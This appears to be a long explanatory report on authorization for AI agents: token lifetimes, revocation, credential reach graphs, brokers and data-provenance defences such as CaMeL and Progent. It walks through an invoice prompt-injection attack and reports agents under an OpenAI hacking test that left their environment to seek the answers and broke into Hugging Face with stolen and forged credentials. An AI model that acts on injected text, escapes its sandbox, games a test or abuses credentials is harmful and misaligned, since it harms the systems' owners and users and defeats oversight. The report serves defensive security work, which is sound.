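| SharePoint Online and Teams | 10 to 40 seconds |
| Exchange Online | Often up to 5 minutes |
| Microsoft Graph | A few seconds to several minutes |
| All four, when a token came from a forbidden network | None |

The testers made only three measurements for each combination of service and event, so the figures are rough. Microsoft warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. The network rule works at once because each service has its own copy of the rule and doesn't wait for an event.

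A more serious weakness is that the program requesting a token chooses whether the new system will cover it. A thief with a stolen refresh token that isn't bound to a device can request an ordinary access token, which these events won't cancel. Insinuator found that Microsoft's own programs often requested ordinary tokens. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) argues that these programs should use revocable tokens whenever possible.

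Continuous access evaluation protects agents that act for themselves less than it protects people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it covers these agents only when they call Microsoft Graph, the company's general interface to its services. It responds when an administrator disables or deletes an agent's identity, or when Microsoft rates that identity as high risk. It doesn't cover managed identities, which let programs on Microsoft's cloud log in without a stored secret.

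### Renewal as a decision point

The authorization server can refuse to renew the token of an agent that is behaving oddly. This works even if a company's services can't receive shared signals. The agent keeps access until its current token expires, which takes at most five minutes with five-minute tokens and an hour with one-hour tokens.

Kasselman and colleagues suggest checking evidence such as the agent's software, configuration and location when issuing or renewing its credentials. Depending on the result, the issuer can refuse the credential or change its type, contents or lifetime. If the reader started running on an unfamiliar machine, for example, the company could give it a two-minute credential while staff investigated.

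A hijacked agent can pass all those checks, so the server also needs evidence of what the agent has been doing. If the reader requests a token for the bank, that request goes to the server. But if the reader opens 2,000 invoices in one night instead of its usual forty, it can use the same token for all of them, so the server has no evidence of this unless the document store reports it.

Renewing tokens more often also gives the server more chances to refuse an honest agent by mistake. If 10,000 agents used five-minute tokens and renewed them halfway through their lifetime, they would make 240,000 requests an hour. A server that wrongly refused one request in 100,000 would interrupt two or three honest agents every hour. It could ask a person to confirm doubtful requests, but nobody may be awake to answer for an agent that works overnight.

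### Can a short lifetime replace revocation?

Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as "an alternative to explicit revocation mechanisms" and point out that automatic expiry is simpler to manage across many agents. Microsoft takes nearly the opposite view. It says a timely response depends on the issuer and the service exchanging events, and that tokens can last longer when they do.

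Each approach works best in different circumstances. A stolen copy stops working when it expires or when the service acts on a cancellation, whichever comes first:

```
time the copy works = the smaller of
    the token's remaining life
    time to detect the theft + time to notify the service
```

A cancellation notice helps with a five-minute token only if the company detects the theft and notifies the service within five minutes. At Exchange Online, the notice alone could take that long. With a 28-hour token, a notice could end the thief's access more than a day early. But if nobody detects the theft, the thief may have access for the full 28 hours, so the longer token is a bad choice wherever detection is poor.

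The disagreement is narrower than it appears from the quotations. Kasselman and colleagues also recommend acting on shared signals, and even with five-minute tokens, somebody has to tell the issuer to stop renewing. A short lifetime can reasonably replace notices to services that do low-risk work, but it must still be possible to cancel a refresh token or disable an agent's registration, or the agent can keep getting new tokens.

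### What the guidance recommends

Current guidance mostly limits ordinary access tokens to an hour. In *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a NIST draft for US government agencies and their cloud providers, Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) recommend no more than one hour in general, and less for riskier services, though they admit that a single limit is hard to set.

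| Source | Credential | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Galluzzo and Regenscheid | Access token | No more than one hour in general |
| Galluzzo and Regenscheid | Access token for a high-risk application | Consider single-use or very short-lived tokens |
| Microsoft | Access token | One hour by default, or up to 28 hours with continuous access evaluation |
| SPIRE | Certificate | One hour by default |
| SPIRE | JWT-SVID | Five minutes by default |
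| Kasselman and colleagues | Agent credential | Short, with an explicit expiry time but no set number |

The NIST draft lets organisations adjust these lifetimes if they have other protections, such as revocation, theft detection or tokens bound to keys. It says refresh tokens for programs should have additional controls, including theft detection and, where possible, revocation and proof that the caller holds the right key.

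It also recommends that an issuer use a token-signing key for at most 30 days if a cloud provider uses the key for several customers, three months if it serves a single customer, and a year if it is on an organisation's own premises. SPIRE's default of 24 hours is much stricter. These limits matter because short-lived tokens don't protect against a stolen signing key.

For Dana's company, a one-minute, single-use token would suit the payment, because the agent needs it for only one request. The reader's nightly check could use five-minute tokens if the authorization server is reliable, or longer ones if an outage would cause more harm than someone reading a few extra invoices.

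## Do these credentials limit lateral movement in practice?

How far an attacker can move depends on which credentials they can get from each system they control and which other systems accept those credentials. A company can draw this as a graph in which each agent or service is a point, and an arrow runs from A to B if an attacker who controls A can get a credential that B accepts. The reach of a compromised agent is every point the attacker can get to from it by following one or more arrows.

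Each kind of limit on a token changes the graph differently. An audience limit removes arrows because services refuse tokens meant for other services. Key binding removes an arrow if the attacker can copy the token at A but not the matching private key. An expiry time removes the arrow when the token expires. A narrower scope leaves the arrow in place but reduces what the attacker can do at B.

### The invoice agents as a graph

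Dana's company has five points: the coordinator, the reader, the payments agent, the document store and the bank. With the shared API key, an attacker can get the key at any of them, because the three agents store it and the two services receive it with every request. All five also accept the key, so each point has an arrow to each of the other four, 20 in total.

If each call has its own audience-bound token, only four arrows remain:

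```
coordinator    → reader
coordinator    → payments agent
reader         → document store
payments agent → bank
```

No arrow leads out of the document store, because the reader's tokens work only there.

| Where the attacker starts | Other systems in reach, shared key | Other systems in reach, audience-bound tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 4 | 4 |
| Reader | 4 | 1 |
| Payments agent | 4 | 1 |
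| Document store | 4 | 0 |
| Bank | 4 | 0 |

The change matters most at the reader, which opens strangers' documents and no longer has a route to the bank. The coordinator's reach stays the same because its job is to call the other agents. To limit a hijacked coordinator, the company has to rely on scope, which can let it request payment of invoice 1182 but not of other invoices. The difference between the two designs also grows as the company adds systems. A sixth system would add ten arrows with the shared key, but usually only one with audience-bound tokens.

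The graph overstates the danger in one respect. An accepted credential lets an attacker call a system but not take it over, and a well-built document store doesn't expose its own keys to callers.

Arrows are also easy to leave out. If an employee has saved the bank password in a document, the reader can get to the bank through the document store. If the authorization server would issue the reader a bank token on request, the reader has an arrow to the bank even before requesting one. A system that stores the server's signing key has an arrow to every service that trusts the server. Some routes don't involve a credential, such as the shared cache that connected Cline's issue-sorting agent to its publishing job.

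### A broker between agents and tools

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, measured reach in a much larger simulated system. They assume that an attacker controls everything an agent's model outputs, and they ask whether the agent can then exceed the authority that someone explicitly gave it. They consider four threats:

| Threat | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Confused deputy | Tricks an agent into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's purpose |
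| Token theft and replay | Copies a bearer token and uses it from somewhere else |
| Privilege escalation by injection | Gets an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't need |
| Compromised sub-agent | Takes over an agent that received too much authority from another agent |

From these threats they derive eight requirements. They then checked which requirements three popular frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) meet by default, and did the same for the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP):

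| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each agent's authority back to a person | No | Partly |
| Only ever narrow authority when passing it on | No | No |
| Bind credentials to the workload that uses them | No | Partly |
| Issue short-lived credentials | No | Yes |
| Replace keys and secrets automatically | No | Partly |
| Cancel authority promptly at every service | No | Partly |
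| Keep a complete, tamper-evident log | No | No |
| Decide on access outside the model | No | Partly |

The evidence for these ratings varies. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, and LangGraph carried out tool calls that the agent's task didn't allow. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code that runs tools, and for MCP they read the July 2026 specification. The MCP ratings are the least reliable, because another table in the same paper rates MCP differently on replacing keys, cancelling authority and logging. The bad result for the three frameworks is also less serious than it looks, because none of them is presented as an authorization system and developers have to add one.

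The paper also compares nine standards, including token exchange, SPIFFE, DPoP and Biscuit, and finds that none meets all eight requirements alone. Dantuluri and Sundi therefore combined ideas from several of them in a broker, a program that sits between agents and their tools:

1. Each agent proves its identity to the broker with a credential modelled on an SVID.
2. The user logs in and approves a task, and the first agent receives a token for it.
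3. To delegate part of the task, that agent asks the broker for another token. The new token is narrower and short-lived, and works only for the agent that will receive it.
4. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token's signature, whether anyone has cancelled it, who is presenting it and whether it permits the action.
5. The broker records the chain of delegation. When someone cancels a token, the broker also rejects every token derived from it.

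The broker is about 160 lines of Python. Its tokens carry a chain of restrictions, like macaroons, but an agent has to go through the broker to narrow a token.

### From 8,100 actions to 1.5

Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 random cases in which an attacker takes over a sub-agent in a system with 8,100 possible actions. In the comparison system, where the first agent passes on a single bearer token that permits everything, the sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions in every case. With the broker, it could take exactly the actions in its assigned task, an average of 1.5.

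This result follows almost entirely from the design. The broker allows only the actions that a token lists, each token listed the actions in its sub-agent's task, and the tasks averaged 1.5 actions. The other figure, 8,100, is the number of actions in the simulated system. With 81,000 actions, the improvement would have looked ten times as large, although the broker would have been no better. Dantuluri and Sundi make a similar point, and put more weight on reach staying the same as the system grows. That is a real advantage, and it matches what happens when Dana's company adds a sixth system.

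The comparison also changes key binding and scope at the same time, because the bearer token was neither bound to a key nor limited in scope. A bearer token that permitted only the sub-agent's task would have given a compromised sub-agent the same reach of 1.5. The simulation therefore provides evidence for narrow scope but not for key binding.

In a separate test of token binding, the broker rejected a stolen token when the thief presented it under another identity, but accepted it when the thief could also present the victim's SVID. Dantuluri and Sundi reasonably describe this as a design assumption rather than a flaw, but the assumption may fail for an agent that can run shell commands.

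The broker blocked all four threats, resisted 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction or using an expired token, and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. These tests help catch programming mistakes, but random guesses would fail against any sound signature scheme. The broker can stop a confused deputy only when the attacker wants something the token doesn't permit.

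Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second on a laptop, not counting any network delay.

The study did not include a live model, so it doesn't show whether agents could finish real work with such narrow tokens. Someone has to predict which one or two actions a task needs, and an agent that finds a damaged file may need a third action. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code.

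The simulation also counts only the actions that a token permits directly. In a real system, one of those actions might be reading a file that contains another credential, which the attacker could then use to gain further access.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills when the agents left their test environment and went looking for the answers to the test. The agents were the attackers and had not been hijacked through injected text, so the incident is evidence about how credentials hold up against a capable attacker, but not about how often injection succeeds.

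Hugging Face first described the intrusion on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), then published a technical timeline on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to trackr.live's analysis of that timeline, *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), the campaign involved about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, roughly two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's systems.

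The campaign inside Hugging Face began with leaked static credentials. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. The agents then exploited software flaws to take control of a production worker, a program that processes uploaded datasets. After that, as trackr.live observes, they rarely needed another software flaw. Nearly every later step used a credential that Hugging Face's systems were built to accept or a permission those systems had already granted.

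In simplified form, the graph looked like this:

```
processing worker   → internal database
processing worker   → cluster's token issuer
token issuer        → other machines in the cluster
cluster's machines  → stored secrets
stored secrets      → company network
stored secrets      → other clusters
stored secrets      → services that trust the signing key
```

The intruders extended their reach most through stored secrets. One object in the cluster (a group of machines that Kubernetes manages together) held 136 keys, so permission to read that object gave as many as 136 further routes of access. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) reports that Hugging Face traced everything the intruders did afterwards to that read. Delinea sells identity products and uses the incident to promote them, but its account of this step agrees with trackr.live's.

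Encrypting the stored secrets would not have helped. The cluster decrypts a secret for any caller with permission to read it, and by then the intruders had that permission.

### Which limits would have stopped each step?

Five of the credentials show how the usual protections would have fared. These judgments are based on the access the intruders had already gained by that point.

| Credential | What it gave the intruders | Shorter life | Narrower scope | Key binding | Stricter issuance |
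|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static database password | Read access to an internal database | No | Partly | No | No |
| 24-hour tokens | A way to take over more machines | No | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Network key | 181 devices on the internal network | Partly | Partly | Only with the private key in hardware | Yes |
| Shared connector credential | Administrator access to other clusters | Probably not | Yes | Only with the private key in hardware | Perhaps |
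| Token-signing key | Forged identity tokens | No | Partly | No | Yes, if the issuer never holds the key |

The database password was in the worker's environment, the values a program receives when it starts. The intruders could read these values before they could run their own code. A credential tied to a private key, used instead of the password, might have stopped them at that stage if the key was stored elsewhere. But Delinea reports that they logged in to the database six minutes after gaining full control of the machine. By then they could have used any credential the worker used, even one issued a minute earlier.

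An intruder who can read the worker's environment again can collect the next credential too, so Delinea goes too far in arguing that short-lived "leased" credentials would have stopped the attack at the first read. Narrower permissions would have limited what the intruders could read from the database, but the worker needed some access to do its job. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruders changed the data or copied it in bulk.

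### The tokens that the cluster issued on request

The intruders used the worker's machine to request tokens from the cluster rather than stealing the 24-hour tokens. The requested tokens belonged to a storage driver, the program that connects containers to disks, and the cluster issued them through its normal, documented interface.

With a five-minute lifetime, the intruders would have had to request a new token 288 times a day, which is trivial for programs that made thousands of requests. Key binding would not have stopped them either, since the issuer would have tied each token to the key that the requester supplied. An audience limit is similarly weak here because the caller can choose the audience. Recent versions of Kubernetes restrict which audiences a machine may request, but trackr.live thinks this rule would very likely have allowed the request, because almost every machine legitimately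 needs tokens that work at the cluster's control interface.

The main problem was the storage driver's permissions, which let it start containers anywhere in the cluster. No other rule prevented those containers from having full access to the underlying machine. According to trackr.live, the intruders used this to spread to eleven machines. If the driver's role had covered only the storage operations it needed, the same 24-hour tokens would have been far less useful to them.

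An issuer could also check whether a machine should be asking for a particular identity, and refuse to give it tokens for a program that isn't running there. That might not have been enough in this case, since storage drivers often run on every machine in a cluster. Abuse is also hard to spot in the logs, because machines request tokens for their own programs all day. According to trackr.live, staff are likely to silence an alert that responds to every request. The site suggests looking for mismatches instead, such as a request for a token with an unusually long lifetime or for a program that isn't on that machine.

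Short lifetimes, audience limits and key binding all depend on the issuer giving tokens only to clients entitled to them, and issuers can have flaws. OpenAI reports that in June, before the intrusion, its agents obtained an administrator token from a package server in OpenAI's research network. The server's renewal service had accepted a forged token with an invalid signature and returned a genuine one.

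### The network key and the connector credential

The network key let new devices join Hugging Face's private network, which uses Tailscale software. It was reusable and long-lived, and the intruders used it to enrol 181 devices, most of them in another company's sandbox. Delinea puts the first use within minutes of the theft, so a one-hour lifetime would not have prevented it, but could have prevented many of the later enrolments. A single-use key would have let the intruders enrol at most one device.

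Tailscale argues that the key did not need to exist. Hugging Face used it to connect temporary machines that test software, and those machines could have proved their workload identity each time they joined. An outside sandbox could not have passed that check, so this is the clearest case among the five for SPIFFE's approach. An intruder who controlled one of the test machines could still have passed. Tailscale has a commercial interest in the feature it recommends, but it is also admitting that customers commonly use its product less safely.

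Storing each device's private key in a security chip would not have helped, because the intruders were adding devices with their own keys. Tailscale supports such storage but turned it off by default on Linux and Windows after some users had trouble with their hardware. Many machines may therefore lack protections that their software supports. Tailscale also says that vaults that issue temporary credentials take a lot of work to set up and maintain.

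The connector credential belonged to an internal service that gave access to Hugging Face's clusters. The clusters shared one credential with full administrator rights. Delinea and trackr.live cite Hugging Face as saying that the intruders gained administrator access to two clusters within one second. OpenAI describes the result more cautiously, saying that they gained administrator-level access to one connected cluster and created a highly privileged container in another. It also says that the credential revealed about 54 destinations.

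Separate credentials with fewer rights would have limited this step more than any change to lifetime, on either account. Delinea says the intruders used the credential about an hour after stealing it, while OpenAI's times suggest a gap of minutes, so only a very short lifetime could have made the stolen copy expire before they used it. Even then, the intruders could have taken a fresh copy while they controlled the cluster's stored secrets. In the graph, the shared credential adds an arrow from the intruders to every cluster that accepted it, just as the shared API key adds an arrow from Dana's reader to every system.

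### A stolen signing key

The intruders also found a private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. With it, they could create a new token whenever an old one expired without going through the issuer, whose log would contain no record of it.

The forged tokens probably exposed somebody else's data, though the accounts differ. OpenAI says one forged token let an agent download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. Delinea says investigators saw the tokens used only to read the intruders' own private datasets, but OpenAI's report came later and draws on its investigation of the agents' activity.

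Audience limits are almost useless against a stolen signing key, because the forger can set the audience to whatever the target service expects. trackr.live first argued that separate audiences would have contained the damage, then withdrew the claim. Services can still refuse a forged token for other reasons, for example if the named user has no access to the file. Separate signing keys for different groups of services would have limited how many services accepted tokens forged with one stolen key.

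Keeping the issuer's signing key in hardware or a cloud signing service is safer because nobody can copy it. But as with an agent's own key, an intruder who controls the issuer could still request signatures. trackr.live therefore recommends a separate signing program that checks each token's user, audience and lifetime before passing it on for signing. At Dana's company, this program could reject any bank token that lasted longer than a minute or lacked an approved invoice.

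After an issuer replaces a stolen signing key, each service continues to accept tokens forged with the old key until it refreshes its copy of the issuer's public keys, which can take hours with some software. In the meantime, the thief can keep making new tokens.

On 13 July, agents took the signing key of a package server in OpenAI's research network. On 19 July, agents running a different model found the key and the code for forging tokens in files the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to make themselves administrators of the server again. OpenAI notes that they did not need to keep a hidden program running on the server, because they could create a new credential at any time.

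### Requests that Hugging Face's systems refused

Some narrowly scoped credentials did limit what an attacker could reach. OpenAI describes an agent that obtained the temporary credentials of one Hugging Face machine. The agent could read information about that machine and the container it had broken into, but the cluster denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. This is better evidence that narrow scope works than the broker simulation, because a capable attacker tried to go further in a real system and failed.

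Delinea adds that Hugging Face's systems denied 84 operations on the credential store and cluster keys. They also denied every change the agents requested through the cloud provider's management interface, although the agents had marked the destructive requests as trial runs and may not have intended to complete them. Two controls unrelated to short-lived or scoped tokens also limited the agents. Network rules kept them from reaching the main production database, and restrictions on what the build system could run stopped an attempt to tamper with that system.

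Meanwhile, Hugging Face's monitoring software had connected the signs of the attack but set the alert's priority too low to call in staff. The refusals worked during that delay because they didn't depend on anyone noticing the intruders.

But an attacker needs only one open path, and other agents found one around the refusals. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, and Delinea counts 271, about 1.5%, in the phases that reached Hugging Face's internal systems. A human attacker might have given up or taken months to find the same path. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders."

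The agents also shared credentials through an improvised message board. A company that calculates reach from one compromised agent at a time will miss the access agents gain by sharing credentials. If one agent can get a token and another can reach the service that accepts it, together they can use a service that neither could use alone. Key binding is more useful here than in most of the five steps above, because a key-bound token posted on the message board is useless without its private key.

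Shared, long-lived credentials also made the clean-up larger. Hugging Face replaced its infrastructure's tokens, network keys, database passwords and signing keys, even on clusters the intruders had never accessed, and rebuilt a core cluster from scratch. It also moved more of its programs to workload identity. Narrower credentials would have allowed less access between systems, leaving Hugging Face with fewer systems to suspect, though some of this work would still have been necessary.

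## What can a hijacked agent still do with a valid token?

Hugging Face's systems refused requests that exceeded a credential's permissions. But a hijacked agent can still do harm with requests its credential allows, and no check on the token will catch those. This is the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker gets a program to misuse its legitimate authority.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

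The term dates from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the notes. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which covered that directory, and let it overwrite the records.

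The customer never had permission to change the billing file. Hardy blames the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources". It had the customer's permissions as well as its own, and no way to tell the operating system which set it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sets of permissions. Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises writing to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but a customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

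### How €480 reaches the attacker

Suppose Dana's company uses short-lived, audience-limited tokens bound to private keys, but its bank tokens specify only the invoice number and the amount. The payments agent fills in the account. The attack then works like this:

1. Hidden text in invoice 1182 makes the reader report the attacker's account number as the supplier's.
2. The reader sends its report to the coordinator over mTLS.
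3. The coordinator asks the payments agent to pay €480 to that account.
4. The payments agent gets a five-minute token and calls the bank.

| What the bank checks | Result |
|---|---|
| Issuer and signature | Pass: the company's authorization server signed the token |
| Audience | Pass: the token is for this bank |
| Expiry time | Pass: the token is a few seconds old |
| Private key | Pass: the payments agent holds it |
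| Scope, invoice and amount | Pass: Dana approved €480 for invoice 1182 |

The bank pays the attacker because the payments agent, like the compiler, applied its own authority to a name that someone else supplied. Nobody stole a credential or exceeded a permission, and the attacker didn't need to hijack the payments agent.

This attack would fail if the token fixed the payee before any model read the invoice. When Dana makes her request, ordinary code can find the matching purchase order, and the authorization server can put the supplier's registered account in the token, using a rich authorization request or a transaction token. The bank then refuses to pay any other account. This is close to Hardy's remedy, because the same token identifies the payee and authorises the payment.

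The attacker's next target is the supplier register. If an agent may update supplier records from incoming email, a fraudulent message can change a supplier's bank details before Dana makes her request. Someone should confirm such changes with the supplier, using contact details the company already has.

### What scope stopped in a controlled test

In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) measured how much harm limiting a token's scope prevents after a model has followed an injection. Five small open models worked through 128 scripted tasks involving files, calendars, email and payments. After each model read the hostile text, Hagverdiyev recorded its next request and replayed it under four set-ups: a broad bearer token, a scoped JWT, a scoped token with DPoP, and a scoped token with a separate policy program.

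The models made 2,054 requests that their tasks didn't permit. With the broad token, 1,649 of them succeeded, and the rest failed for other reasons. With each of the scoped set-ups, none succeeded. DPoP and the policy program gave no protection beyond what scope gave here, as expected in a test where nobody stole a token.

The zero was almost guaranteed, as Hagverdiyev acknowledges. The test counted a model as compromised only if it requested something outside the task's permitted actions and resources, which the scoped tokens ruled out. A request that served the attacker but stayed within scope would have counted as normal. In an earlier pilot, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice, and the scope didn't prevent it.

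### Authenticated senders, untrusted text

mTLS shows the coordinator that a message came from the reader. It doesn't show who wrote the sentences in it, and some of them may have come from the supplier's document. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* points out that an attacker needs no access to the channel between agents, because a compromised agent passes the malicious text on through its normal messages. Models may also be too ready to trust one another. In tests reported in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model carried out a harmful request when another agent made it.

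*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains the gap with two graphs. One records who passed authority to whom, and the other where information came from. An ordinary access token describes just the first graph, which leaves out the reader. Only the second would show that the account number came from a stranger's PDF, and a service needs both to decide whether the payment is safe.

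Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, simulated the compromise of an agent that approves others' work by replacing it with a routine that forged approvals. Without further checks, every unsafe action went ahead. When the final agent also required a signed token and checked a separate list of permitted actions, no unsafe actions went ahead, even though the approvals were still forged.

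They then gave the attacker the signing secret. The token alone stopped none of the unsafe actions, and the list alone stopped all of them. This comparison was a single run of 60 tasks, but it supports their conclusion that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission".

Failed injections can still block legitimate work, so an attacker who can't redirect Dana's payments might be able to stop them. When Safin and colleagues planted fake approvals in documents instead, no unsafe action went ahead, but the genuine approving agent became overcautious and rejected about half of the legitimate tasks. An extra model call that removed the fake approvals cut this to 7.4%.

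### Permitted actions that add up

Muruaga's gateway can stop an agent from sending email after it has read a confidential file. The same kind of leak can involve two agents, for example if the reader agent opens a supplier's contract and the coordinator agent emails the prices to a competitor. An attacker can also steal through repeated small payments. If the company lets agents pay up to €500 without further approval, an attacker who gets 20 false invoices for €480 each into the system can collect €9,600, with a separate valid token for each payment.

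According to Surapani and colleagues, the two main unsolved problems in agent authorization are limiting such accumulated effects and enforcing rules at the moment an agent acts. A token describes one grant, so a service that checks only the token can't detect the pattern.

Some patterns can be detected before the agent starts. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the security of a whole plan. The model writes its plan as a short program, and the system maps every path the program could take. It then tests each path against rules about order, such as a rule that approval must always come before payment. If a path breaks a rule, the system returns that path to the model so it can repair the plan before calling any tool. The map simplifies loops, so the system may reject some safe plans. Checking one plan also doesn't show what other plans have already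 spent, so catching the 20 invoices would still require a running total.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

A company can keep credentials out of the model's reach, as Kasselman and colleagues require, with a credential broker. This is a separate program that holds credentials for agents and attaches them to approved requests:

1. The payments agent's model asks to pay invoice 1182.
2. The agent's program sends that request to the broker without a bank token.
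3. The broker checks the agent's SVID and decides whether the agent may make this call.
4. The broker gets a bank token, attaches it and forwards the request.
5. The broker returns the bank's reply, but not the token.

Storing credentials in the agent's own program offers less protection, because that program can leak them without involving the model. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that let a malicious code repository extract data, including API keys, before the user had agreed to trust the repository. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

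A broker alone would not prevent the false payment to the attacker, because it would attach a valid token to that request too. A broker that serves many agents also has broad authority, so it can become a confused deputy unless it checks the details of each request.

### Checking each call against rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put those checks in a program between the agent and its tools. For Dana's request, a rule could be:

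```
allow pay_invoice when {
    invoice == "1182" and payee == "supplier-0047" and amount <= 480
}
```

The program blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it sees any untrusted content, and can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, which is software that settles logical questions, compares the old rules with the new ones. If *A* is the set of calls that the rules allow, a change takes effect automatically only when:

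```
A(new rules) ⊆ A(old rules)
```

Any change that would allow an additional call needs approval. In tests on AgentDojo with an agent running GPT-4o, the system cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the simulated user approved every expansion. With a person reviewing the rules, the rate fell to zero. On Agent Security Bench, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used tools that looked very similar to those the task needed.

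Automatic narrowing could go wrong for Dana. Suppose the first rules allow payment to any account. After reading the invoice, the model might propose limiting payments to the account printed on it. The new rules allow fewer calls, so they take effect without approval, and the agent can now pay only the attacker. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop attacks that stay within the minimum privileges a task needs.

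Rules that list what is allowed are safer than rules that list what is forbidden. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, which found that 69.0% to 98.6% of them could be bypassed, depending on the technique. The enforcement methods Rashidi reviews all assume that whoever writes the rules is honest.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, a system in which the services check the agent's calls. The user signs the text of the task, and each service works out for itself which calls the task should produce. In one example, the user asks to pay off a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account. Citi signs a statement that the balance is $1,200. Chase divides that by four and accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user.

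Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 altered calls. All 100 tasks ran without interrupting the user when the task descriptions were complete, but only 71 did with the original, vaguer descriptions. The researchers count all 634 altered calls as blocked, but PAuth referred them to the user, who could still have approved them.

"Pay the invoice in this file" is a vague task description because the bank can't predict what the file contains. PAuth lets the agent read the file first and rewrite the task with the account number highlighted for Dana to confirm. If the invoice has a false account number, the only protection is that Dana might notice it. If the company's supplier register signs the correct number instead, the bank can check it without relying on Dana.

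### Tracking where data came from

Dana's company could also forbid payments to any account number that came from an outside document. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, enforces rules of this kind. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted documents but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks the rules before every tool call. In simplified form:

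```
account = quarantined_model("Find the account number", invoice)
pay(account, 480)                            # refused: came from the invoice

account = supplier_register("supplier-0047")
pay(account, 480)                            # allowed
```

The hidden text can change what the quarantined model returns, but it can't add a step to the program.

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its protection can fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. Text hidden in the database gave instructions to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The first two agents correctly handled this text as data, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its instructions to the third agent. The third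 agent treated everything in those instructions as trusted and sent the email.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the record of where each value came from. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Two older models account for most of the 12.9%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark provides little evidence about stronger attacks.

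The protection also lowered agents' completion rate on a separate set of industrial tasks. Giving each agent CaMeL reduced the rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without rules on data, so they measured only whether an attacker could change an agent's steps. The attack on Dana's invoice changes a value but not the steps. To stop it, the company would need a rule like one in *CaMeLoT* that forbids taking a payment's recipient or amount from untrusted data.

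Tracking is harder when one model reads everything, because any part of its context might have influenced its answer. Cautious tracking marks the whole answer as untrusted, and soon almost everything is. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested an existing tracker called FIDES. FIDES raised an alarm in 94 of 140 harmless cases and missed 23 of 40 cases in which untrusted data influenced the agent's actions without appearing in the call. For example, an invoice marked "final demand" might make an agent pay early, though those words appear nowhere in the payment.

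*Sightline* (2026) reports progress on reducing false alarms by keeping only the labels of inputs that appear to have influenced a call. In its tests, this method removed more unnecessary labels than the others, and no attack got past the rule against untrusted data.

### Asking Dana on her phone

A company can have a person approve risky actions, but a hijacked agent may control the window in which it asks. Kasselman and colleagues therefore say that clicking "yes" in the agent's own interface is not enough. The approval has to lead to a grant from the authorization server. They suggest OpenID Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), in which the server contacts the user through a separate channel:

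1. The payments agent asks the authorization server for permission to make the payment.
2. The server sends a notification to Dana's phone.
3. Dana approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, the server issues the token.

The agent never handles Dana's login and can't approve the request for her. But CIBA assumes the client starts the approval process. Kasselman and colleagues warn that it is a poor fit when approval becomes necessary partway through a task, and that this case may need further standards work.

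Frequent approval requests also tire users. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. The researchers argue that users can't realistically check so many calls and so turn on automatic approval. A study of 290 reports of agents misusing files, described by Rashidi, found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access and constantly approving its actions.

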